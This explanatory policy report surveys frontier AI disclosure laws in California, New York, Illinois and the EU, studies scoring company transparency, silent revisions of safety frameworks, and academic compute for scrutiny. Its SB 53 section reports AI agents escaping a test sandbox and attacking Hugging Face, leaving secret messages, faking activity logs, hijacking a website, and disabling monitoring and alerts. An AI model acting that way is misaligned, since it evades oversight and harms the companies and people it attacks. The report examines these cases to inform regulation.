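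The Attorney General is unlikely to learn the answer from the card itself, so SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. If employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents have reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law, a developer may not stop them from telling the authorities or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports and update the reporting employee monthly on the investigation.

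Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, and 0.01% for a company with revenue of $10 billion. The penalty clause refers only to large developers, so a smaller one that published nothing would apparently face no fine under the law.

A company can also incur the fine by breaking its own framework. This may encourage companies to write vague frameworks, because outsiders would struggle to show that a company had broken a promise of "appropriate safeguards".

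### Training data under AB 2013

A second California disclosure law, AB 2013, took effect on the same day as SB 53 and applies much more broadly, with no compute or revenue threshold. Anyone who has offered Californians a generative AI system released since the start of 2022 must post documentation about its training data, and must do so again before each substantial modification.

The documentation is a high-level summary of twelve items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed any of it, when it was collected, and whether the developer used synthetic data. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably rely on California's general law against unfair business practices. Researchers have begun to assess the quality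 of the documentation companies have posted.

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, sued to block the law in December 2025. It argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, compelled it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and was too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case. He accepted that details about datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not shown what was distinctive about its own, such as an unusual source or cleaning method. The ruling suggests that a developer will need specific evidence to win a trade-secret claim, and that a general claim that competitors would benefit may not be enough.

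### New York, Illinois and the European Union

| | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | European Union: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| Who has the heavier duties | Frontier developers above a revenue threshold | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
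| What the public gets | Safety framework and a report at each release | Safety framework, a report at each release and redacted audit reports | A summary of training data; summaries of safety documents in some cases |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Independent audit | None | Yearly | No general audit; the Code calls for outside evaluation, with exceptions |
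| Regulator | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | European Commission's AI Office |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version in March 2026. The original bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final law lowered the fines and dropped the outside audits included in earlier drafts, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The law also exempts academic research and charges large developers to fund oversight.

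That money will support an office with the power to write rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, lists this power among the law's main features. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power. It can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports, but it cannot change what developers must report. New York's office may therefore be able to respond to a new kind of incident without waiting for the legislature.

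Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It goes beyond the other two laws by making developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The company must keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years after that, publish a redacted version and send copies to the state (Hoodline, *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat*, 2026).

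In Illinois, whistleblower protections and requirements to report to the state take effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements don't take effect until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks of internal use, as they do in California.

The EU's AI Act relies more on a regulator. All providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. The summary must follow an official template and list, among other things, the largest 10% of the web domains they scraped. California's AB 2013 requires nothing so specific. Providers must also keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can demand. Those whose models pose systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

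The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each model with systemic risk, but they need to publish summaries only if this helps assess or reduce the risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. European officials may therefore learn far more about a model than Californian officials do, but the European public may get less information than an American system card provides.

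The EU also has stronger sanctions. The Commission can demand access to a model, evaluate it, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% is $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

### SB 53's first year

Some developers prepared for the law early, including Anthropic, which published a compliance framework in December 2025. The confidential filings are much harder to assess because the public cannot see who has sent the state a summary or an incident report. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

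The first prominent allegation of a breach came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had violated its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the framework requires safeguards to prevent such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities, and the Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put these in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it required these safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, which OpenAI did not believe this model could do.

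This dispute is possible only because SB 53 legally requires a company to follow its own framework. But the way a company drafts its framework can still protect it. In this case, the Attorney General would have to prove that OpenAI breached an ambiguous sentence that OpenAI itself wrote.

Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law. OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed the attack themselves.

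The threshold is high because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. Someone must have died or suffered injury after a theft of model weights or a loss of control, or a catastrophic risk must have come about. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that New York and Illinois use the same definition, and they examine whether the attack fits the fourth kind, which has three main elements:

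- **The model deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring.** This was arguable in July, when nobody outside knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
- **It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.** OpenAI was evaluating the agents at the time, but on hacking tasks inside a sandbox. It had not set out to see whether they would deceive it or attack a real company.
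- **The incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small.

In late August, more than two weeks after Snow gave his view, an independent report by METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. This evidence of deception strengthens the case on the first element, but the third remains doubtful. Arnold and Llerena argue that drafting the law this way defeats its purpose, because officials often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or increased risk until they have the information a report would provide.

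The law also missed other cases. Mission Local lists incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and one in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which seems closer to the fourth kind of incident. If OpenAI filed a report about it, the public would not know.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August. He served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, misled the public about its safeguards, and failed to follow its own internal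 policies.

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The older laws have practical advantages, since SB 53 provides for fines, whereas Bonta is asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. SB 53 does not prevent such suits, because its duties add to those under other laws.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, a figure that had not appeared in SB 53's public documents. The complaint also accuses the company of answering subpoenas mainly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. If so, even subpoenas have met resistance. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had shared information constructively, had published technical and independent reports,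 and was being singled out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, took a similar approach in November when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on that older law, because private groups cannot sue for SB 53's penalties.

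### Federal pre-emption

SB 53 does not apply where a federal statute pre-empts it, but Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI statute. In late 2025, the White House issued an executive order to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the state duties remain in force unless Congress or a court removes them.

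Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the laws in California, New York and Illinois are similar enough to serve as a national standard in practice, because developers release the same models everywhere. Companies often argue that separate state laws create a patchwork, and some differences do remain. For example, developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in the other two states. A developer can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours.

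OpenAI supports what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard. It opposed California's first frontier AI bill and did not support SB 53 until after Governor Gavin Newsom had signed it. In August 2026 it asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that less than a year earlier some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws.

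### Is disclosure enough?

In 2024, before SB 53, the California Legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, to hire outside auditors every year, and to be able to shut a model down. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it applied stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A draft of SB 53 also required yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the final law dropped them.

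*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends starting with disclosure. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in ineffective policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. Under SB 53, companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and the government checks their claims. That evidence can inform later laws.

SB 53 does more for the first half of this plan than the second. It gives the Office of Emergency Services reports, but no power to inspect a company or test a model. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

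Arnold and Llerena would keep disclosure as the main requirement but expand it. They want developers to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, and to report regularly on unreleased models. They would also let agencies update the rules and investigate. After the Hugging Face attack, for instance, officials could have asked how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings. To limit the burden, developers could send a brief notice first and the details after they had dealt with the incident.

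They also point out that a law creates a bad incentive if it makes companies report their risk assessments without setting a minimum standard for them, because a company can then reduce what it has to report by assessing less. SB 53 is open to this objection because it requires summaries of "any assessment" of internal use and leaves the method to the company's framework.

Supporters of audits doubt that better reports will be enough. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, said the bill would have let the state begin mandatory audits and require companies to do more to prevent such incidents. These claims are hard to test because SB 1047's audits would have begun only in 2026, so OpenAI might have had one audit or none before its agents escaped.

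An audit is also less useful if it measures a company against its own framework, because a developer that made modest promises can pass easily. But an auditor could still discover that a company was not monitoring its agents as promised, which an outsider could not learn from reading the framework. That seems a real improvement over SB 53, although the first Illinois audits are more than a year away.

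California is preparing for AI audits but has not added an audit requirement to SB 53. In September 2026 Newsom signed one law that sets criteria for independent AI verification organisations and another that creates a register of auditors by 2029. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing.

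A power to block releases would go further, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the escape happened during testing and OpenAI had not released the more powerful of the two models involved. To prevent such an incident, a regulator would need authority over how companies train and test models. Officials have less information about training and testing than about releases, and companies have more to lose from delays at that stage.

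The shutdown mechanism in SB 1047 would at least have applied to unreleased models. Newsom revived the idea in September 2026, when he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules that include a "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The usefulness of a kill switch would depend on monitoring. According to the Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack.

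## What studies that score company disclosures have found

State disclosure laws are so new that most evidence on what AI companies reveal comes from voluntary reports. The longest-running measurement is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose team scored companies in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 to 58, then fell to 41. Wan and colleagues interpret the fall as a deterioration in transparency, which is a broader conclusion than their figures support.

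### How the index works

The team drew the original 100 indicators from research on AI transparency, and outside researchers and a five-member advisory board reviewed the 2025 revision. Each indicator is worth one point, with no partial credit. After setting the indicators, the team chooses companies for their importance and variety.

The researchers have gathered information differently for each edition of the index. In 2023 they searched the internet themselves. In 2024 they had companies write the reports, partly because a search could miss information, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024). In 2025 they used both methods.

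For the six reports that the team wrote in 2025, it also had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources. On average, the agent found relevant material that the humans had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed material that the humans had found on 8. The 2023 scores relied on human searching alone, so they were probably somewhat too low. If so, part of the rise in 2024 came from finding more of the existing information.

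Two team members score every answer separately, then discuss any they scored differently. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions, so the criteria seem clear enough to apply consistently, at least for the people who wrote them.

Each company then sees its draft scores and can object. In 2025, companies on average clarified, corrected or updated 18.9 answers and gained 9.7 points, while AI21 Labs gained 19. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much work its staff put into responding.

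### The 2025 scores

The last column of this table counts only the ten indicators about the model's risks and what the company did to reduce them.

| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score | Who wrote the 2025 report | Risk and mitigation points, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Company | 9 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | Company | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | Company | 6 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Index team | 7 |
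| Google | 47 | 41 | Company | 3 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | Company | 5 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | Company | 7 |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | 32 | Index team | 2 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Company | 1 |
| Alibaba | Not scored | 26 | Index team | 0 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Index team | 1 |
| Midjourney | Not scored | 14 | Index team | 0 |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 | Index team | 0 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition of the index. Only three companies scored above 50, and the other ten averaged 30. The Stanford centre that runs the index has partnerships with IBM and Google, which the team discloses and says did not affect the results.

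Companies disclosed least about their training data. They earned 15% of the points for describing its size, languages and subject matter and for letting outsiders examine or replicate it, and eight of the 13 earned none. They earned 25% for disclosing how people use their models, 26% for compute and 29% for the models' impact. Developers disclose the least about compute for the models that, by Epoch AI's estimates, probably took the most compute to train. This is a problem for laws that use training compute to decide which companies to regulate.

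Companies scored much higher on their acceptable-use policies (69%) and on protections for people who build on or use their models (75%). This information costs little to publish and can help a company sell its product or defend itself in court.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for the safety of the most advanced models. Its five scored members (Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta) all finished in the middle, with 31 to 46 points. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from a high one. The researchers know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

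This explanation is plausible, but five companies are too few to test it. The totals also don't show how companies differed in what they chose to disclose. Anthropic and OpenAI scored the same on 85 of the 100 indicators, while Meta matched each of the other four on fewer than 70. Microsoft, also a member, declined to take part.

### How much did transparency fall?

The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, mostly because the team scored a different set of companies. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from 55.3 to 49.2, which accounts for about 6 points of the drop. The addition of four companies that averaged 21.5 lowered the overall average by another 8.5 points. The remaining 2.6 points came from dropping five companies that had scored fairly well in 2024.

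Even the 6-point fall depends on who wrote the reports. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own in 2024, but in 2025 the team compiled theirs from public information. Reports written by companies averaged 54 points in 2025, compared with 25 for those the team compiled.

Authorship does not explain all of that gap. Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators on which companies earn points only for things anyone can find, such as public model weights or a change log. The companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of 6 and the others averaged 3.5, so the others do seem more secretive. But the seven companies that wrote their own reports both times lost only 1.9 points on average.

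The questions also became harder, since the team had replaced or revised all but nine of them. Those seven companies could therefore have become slightly more open even though they lost 1.9 points.

Wan and colleagues also list six companies that lost points: Amazon (2), Anthropic (5), Google (6), OpenAI (14), Meta (29) and Mistral (37). Their average loss was 15.5 points, or 6.75 without Meta and Mistral. But the list leaves out AI21 Labs, which lost 9 points, and the two companies that improved, IBM and Writer, which gained 31 and 16.

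The evidence of declining disclosure is stronger for particular companies. Meta and OpenAI wrote their own reports in both years and still lost many points. Companies also disclosed less on some of the nine unchanged indicators, where stricter questions cannot explain the drop. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it had trained on. Meta still disclosed the type of chip it used, but not how many.

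These comparisons involve different models, however. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2, its flagship in 2024, but none for Llama 4. Mistral's flagship in 2024 was Mistral 7B, whose weights are public, and in 2025 it was Medium 3, whose weights are not. Some of Mistral's 37-point fall is therefore due to the change of model.

The index shows that some important companies disclosed less about their newest models, but the 17-point fall is a poor measure of the industry's trend. The drop in cooperation is clearer, since half as many companies wrote a report as in 2024.

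Bommasani and colleagues publish the index on a website, where the latest edition is from December 2025. Wan and colleagues expect the EU's compulsory summaries of training data to raise scores from 2026. Scores in the next edition could show whether this happens, if the team keeps the questions on data the same.

### Does scoring companies make them disclose more?

In 2024 the 14 companies released previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This added 14.2 points to the average score, which would otherwise have been about 44. AI21 Labs published its first model card (a short description of a model and its uses) for the model the team was scoring. The team's request almost certainly prompted much of this disclosure, because the companies wrote the reports for the index.

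Some of the new information was minor. The largest share concerned the people who produce training data, and much of that came from companies stating that they had hired no such workers. OpenAI's only addition was an explanation that it had withdrawn an earlier tool for detecting AI-generated content because the tool was inaccurate.

It is harder to tell whether a public ranking changes what companies normally do. The 2024 study had no control group, because every company it scored had agreed to write a report. The nearest comparison is between the eight companies that had also been scored in 2023 and the six that had not, and the returning companies averaged only one point more. If the first ranking had a strong effect, the gap should have been larger. However, more of the newcomers published their model weights, which tends to go with higher scores and could have narrowed the gap.

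Not all of the new disclosures lasted. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported the compute, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not do so for its next model. The old figures are still public, but they are of little use for assessing the current model.

The evidence on security is more encouraging. According to Wan and colleagues, an earlier study looked at 16 companies that had voluntarily promised the White House to protect their model weights. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were doing so. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their measures, and Wan and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the index. But the two groups of companies differ, and California and the EU were finishing their rules on frontier models at about the same time.

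The index seems good at getting willing companies to write down what they already know, but it has much less influence on a company that declines to take part.

### What a high score leaves out

A high score does not mean that a company's answers are true. IBM's figures for chip-hours conflicted, and so did Writer's in 2024. Writer reported training its model on 1,024 A100 chips for 74 days and using 910,000 chip-hours, but 1,024 chips would provide 1.8 million chip-hours in that time.

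Writer also reported 8.2 × 10^23 operations of training compute. To do this in 910,000 chip-hours, the chips would have had to run at about 80% of their top speed, which is implausibly high. With 1.8 million chip-hours, they would have run at a normal 40%, so the 910,000 figure is probably wrong. Bommasani and colleagues cite these numbers as an example of new information without mentioning that they conflict.

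A high total is also a poor guide to safety, because every indicator counts equally. Disclosing how much water a training run used earns as many points as publishing the results of risk tests. Writer scored 72 and OpenAI 35, but OpenAI scored higher on risks and mitigations, with 7 out of 10 to Writer's 4. Writer's lead came from other categories, including compute, where it earned all nine points and OpenAI earned none.

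Even the points for risk reward disclosure, so a company can earn them by reporting alarming results. The same score can also matter more for some companies than for others. Midjourney, which makes images, tied with xAI, which trains frontier language models, but xAI's silence about risks seems far more worrying.

The scores also don't measure whether anyone uses the information. Some companies told the team in 2024 that they took part because customers had asked about transparency. This suggests business customers are one audience, but it is weak evidence that regulators or the public read the reports.

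Scoring can encourage companies to write for the scorers. In 2025 the team gave companies a sample answer for every question, and almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of the samples. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that companies can game transparency measures and that being transparent is different from being responsible.

### How developers report their tests

The index also provides some evidence about the quality of system cards and similar documents, because several indicators cover how companies report their evaluations.

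| What the company disclosed in 2025 | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 1 |
| Which outside parties it contracts to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Tests of how well its mitigations work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 0 |
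| How many test questions were in the training data | 0 |

Almost every company published results on how capable its model is, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI met the standard for reporting risk tests. This difference is unsurprising, because good capability results help sell a model. Outsiders can rarely repeat either kind of test.

Many of these documents also omit basic facts about the model. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored zero on describing properties of their models such as size and architecture.

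A company's cards can also become less informative from one model to the next. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 explained how human reviewers and automated systems found users who broke its rules, and how it warned, suspended or banned them. The index team found only sparse information about enforcement in o3's card, such as a statement that the model can refuse to generate an image that may violate OpenAI's policies.

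These counts show whether a company reported a test, but not whether the test was good. A card could satisfy most of these indicators even if the risk tests it describes are too easy to reveal a problem.

### Unannounced changes to safety frameworks

The index scores companies at one moment, but a company can publish a strong commitment and later weaken it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often developers change their safety frameworks without telling readers what changed.

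Zhu collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks, along with the companies' accounts of each revision, such as changelogs and blog posts. Seven developers had published more than one labelled version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced what happened to each commitment. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a result.

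For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. There were 392 material changes in the eight revisions for which the company had published an account:

| How the company's account treated the change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It identified the change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
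| It mentioned the commitment or the general type of change, but not the direction or substance | 134 | 34% |
| It did not mention the change, even in general terms | 118 | 30% |

Companies failed to announce 64% of material changes by a strict standard and 30% by a lenient one. These rates exclude the other four revisions, all by xAI, which published no account of them.

In the first version of its framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The second version contains only a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation, and OpenAI did not list the change among the twelve items in its changelog. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly as AI research speeding up substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate. It removed the number and the dates, while saying in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability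 levels.

Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. By the strict standard, companies failed to announce 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Zhu does not conclude that they were hiding anything, since changelog writers may focus on the new measures they are proud of.

The 75% figure leaves out 173 entirely new commitments. With those included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes, so companies were adding some commitments to their frameworks while weakening others.

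The share of changes that went unannounced also depends on how finely one divides a document. If a company changes five commitments by rewriting one section, Zhu's main method counts five changes. When Zhu counted by section instead, the unannounced share fell to 49% on the strict standard and 20% on the lenient one.

Another weakness is that Zhu designed the categories and settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. The other coders were all versions of Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. They agreed closely with Zhu's final decisions about which changes were material, but much less about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. The 30% figure is therefore more reliable than the 64%.

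SB 53 requires a large developer to give its reasons for a material change to its framework, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. A company can satisfy both with a general description. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards, but eight revisions are too few to show whether the law made a difference.

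Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and its direction. They could also publish a marked-up copy of the old text, as Anthropic has done for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest one. In the one marked-up revision that Zhu traced in full, the markings showed all five material changes, but the written summaries did not fully cover two of them.

Either remedy would make audits more useful, because an auditor who checks a company against only the current version of its framework will not notice that the company promised more in last year's version.

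### Three gaps in the rules on training data

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the statements that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic posted under California's AB 2013. It uses them to support a broader argument that rules on training data have three gaps.

**The specification gap** is the difference between a rule's purpose and the information it requires. For example, a novelist may want to know whether a company trained a model on her book. AB 2013 requires the company to say whether its data includes any copyrighted material, but she learns almost nothing from that. She would need to ask about her particular book, and Shen and colleagues found no current policy that lets her do so.

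**The enforcement gap** is the gap between what a rule requires and what happens if a company ignores it or lies. Shen and colleagues compare AI rules with American nutrition labels, which are often cited as a model for them. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it sampled had incorrect vitamin A and C content on their labels. It later stopped checking labels by random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

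Training data is even harder to check. Querying a model can't show outsiders whether a text was in its training data, because a model can learn from a text without ever reproducing it, and researchers have found models completing, word for word, passages that were not in their training data. The penalties for violating AB 2013 are also weak, probably at most $2,500 per violation, whereas an honest answer could help copyright owners sue. A company may reasonably decide that saying too little is less of a financial risk.

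**The impact gap** is the gap between publishing information and changing behaviour. For disclosure to work, readers have to understand the information and have a better product to switch to, and companies have to respond by improving their practices. Companies may respond in other ways. For example, after a US law required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, partly because companies were less likely to be penalised for reporting too much than too little.

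Google's statement under AB 2013 is a single brief text covering its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. It acknowledges that the datasets may include copyrighted material and that some contain personal information. This protects Google from the charge of hiding anything, but readers cannot tell which products used which data.

OpenAI's statement is also short. Apart from a mention of synthetic data, its list of sources is close to the system-card sentence for which OpenAI received no point in the 2025 index, so the law seems to have added little. Anthropic's statement is the most detailed. In it, the company tries to cover every item in the law, including some of its methods for acquiring and processing data. Shen and colleagues conclude that even this statement is not specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

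The researchers read only three companies' statements, soon after the law took effect, and did not score them systematically, so their examples illustrate the problem but do not show how common it is. Two of them, Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman, also helped create the transparency index. The researchers acknowledge in their paper that it is unclear what each of the index's data indicators is meant to achieve, so the index has the same specification gap.

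Shen and colleagues recommend that each disclosure rule have one clear purpose, a standard form, and an agency with the staff and money to enforce it. They also want companies to file their disclosures on a single website. Most consumers could not understand a full account of a model's training data, so Shen and colleagues would write the rules mainly for journalists, academics and non-profits who can interpret it for everyone else.

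## Why researchers say they need more computing power, and what surveys show

Shen and colleagues suggest that academics, journalists and non-profits interpret companies' disclosures for everyone else. To do this, some of them will have to test models as well as read about them. Testing takes compute, and companies own most of it. Many academics want governments to pay for more compute. The survey evidence for this request is mixed, partly because the surveys cover AI research as a whole, and only a small part of the field checks frontier models.

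### Four uses for academic compute

Brundage and colleagues recommended in 2020 that governments spend substantially more on computing for academics, so that academics could verify what companies say. Their paper proposed four uses for this computing.

Academics could build open alternatives to commercial systems. In 2020 most AI developers still published their methods, so the cost of computing was often what stopped outsiders from building an equivalent model that anyone could inspect.

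With more computing power, researchers could also test commercial models on their own machines. Remote testing needs little compute, but a local copy is easier to test and may reveal problems that remote testing misses. Even in 2020, some language models were too large to run on one computer.

Researchers can also use compute to run AI systems that test other AI systems. An automated tester can try thousands of versions of a dangerous request and adapt after each refusal. Brundage and colleagues expected such tests to need more compute as models became more complex.

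Finally, academics could check claims about compute itself by repeating a training run, which could expose even invented figures that agree with one another.

Brundage and colleagues are less sure how much compute it would take to check developers' claims. In a footnote, they point out that training a model takes more compute than running it, so a checker may not need as much as the developer. They still assume that more would help, because large models take a lot of compute to run and checking one claim may take many runs. They also say governments should weigh the benefits against other uses of public money.

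### Why academics in particular?

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons to expect academics to behave differently from companies. If they behaved the same way, giving them more compute would do little for accountability.

One reason is independence. A company that has invested heavily in a technology has little reason to fund research that questions it. Employees who do such research anyway risk losing their jobs, while tenured professors are much harder to dismiss. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, which reportedly led Google to dismiss an employee who co-wrote it.

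Academics are also more willing to publish what they find, because they build their careers on publications. A company that publishes its model's flaws may embarrass itself or reveal trade secrets.

Besiroglu and colleagues looked for this difference by comparing how often researchers released their code. From a random sample of 565 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, they examined the 94 that introduced a new model. All-academic teams released their code 81% of the time. After adjusting for the year and the number of authors, they estimate that the rate for all-industry teams was about 32 percentage points lower, or roughly 49%.

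The difference is large, but the sample is only 94 papers, and the margin of error runs from about 2 points to more than 60. A team can also release a model's code without ever looking for its flaws, so the difference is only indirect evidence that academics make better critics.

Companies have their own advantage, because they can watch how a model behaves when large numbers of people use it. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore expect company and academic scrutiny to complement each other. But they doubt that companies have enough reason to scrutinise themselves. Customers often don't understand the risks, so a safer product may not sell better, and a company that spends months on testing may lose its lead.

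Adan and colleagues argue that independence also depends on who supplies the compute. Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026) reports that academics are turning to the private sector as machine learning increases their computing needs.

### What a small research group can do with four chips

Some kinds of scrutiny need far more compute than others, and a short calculation shows how large the difference is. The time a job takes is:

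time = operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Suppose a research group has four A100s, a type of Nvidia GPU common in universities. Each has a top speed of about 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second. Suppose also that their utilisation, the share of that speed they reach in practice, is 40%.

If the group tried to repeat a training run at California's threshold of 10^26 operations, it would take:

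10^26 ÷ (4 × 3.1 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 2 × 10^11 seconds ≈ 6,400 years

Now suppose the group wants to test an open model with 70 billion parameters. It plans a million test conversations of a thousand tokens each, or a billion tokens in all. Assume that running a model takes two operations per parameter per token, compared with six for training. The tests then take 2 × 7 × 10^10 × 10^9 = 1.4 × 10^20 operations:

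1.4 × 10^20 ÷ (4 × 3.1 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 2.8 × 10^5 seconds ≈ 3 days

The training run needs about 700,000 times as much compute as the tests.

Few universities have much larger clusters. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026) describes the roughly 1,100-GPU cluster at Harvard's Kempner Institute as among the strongest in academia. The last column of this table assumes that all these GPUs are H100s, which are about three times as fast as A100s, and that they also run at 40% of top speed.

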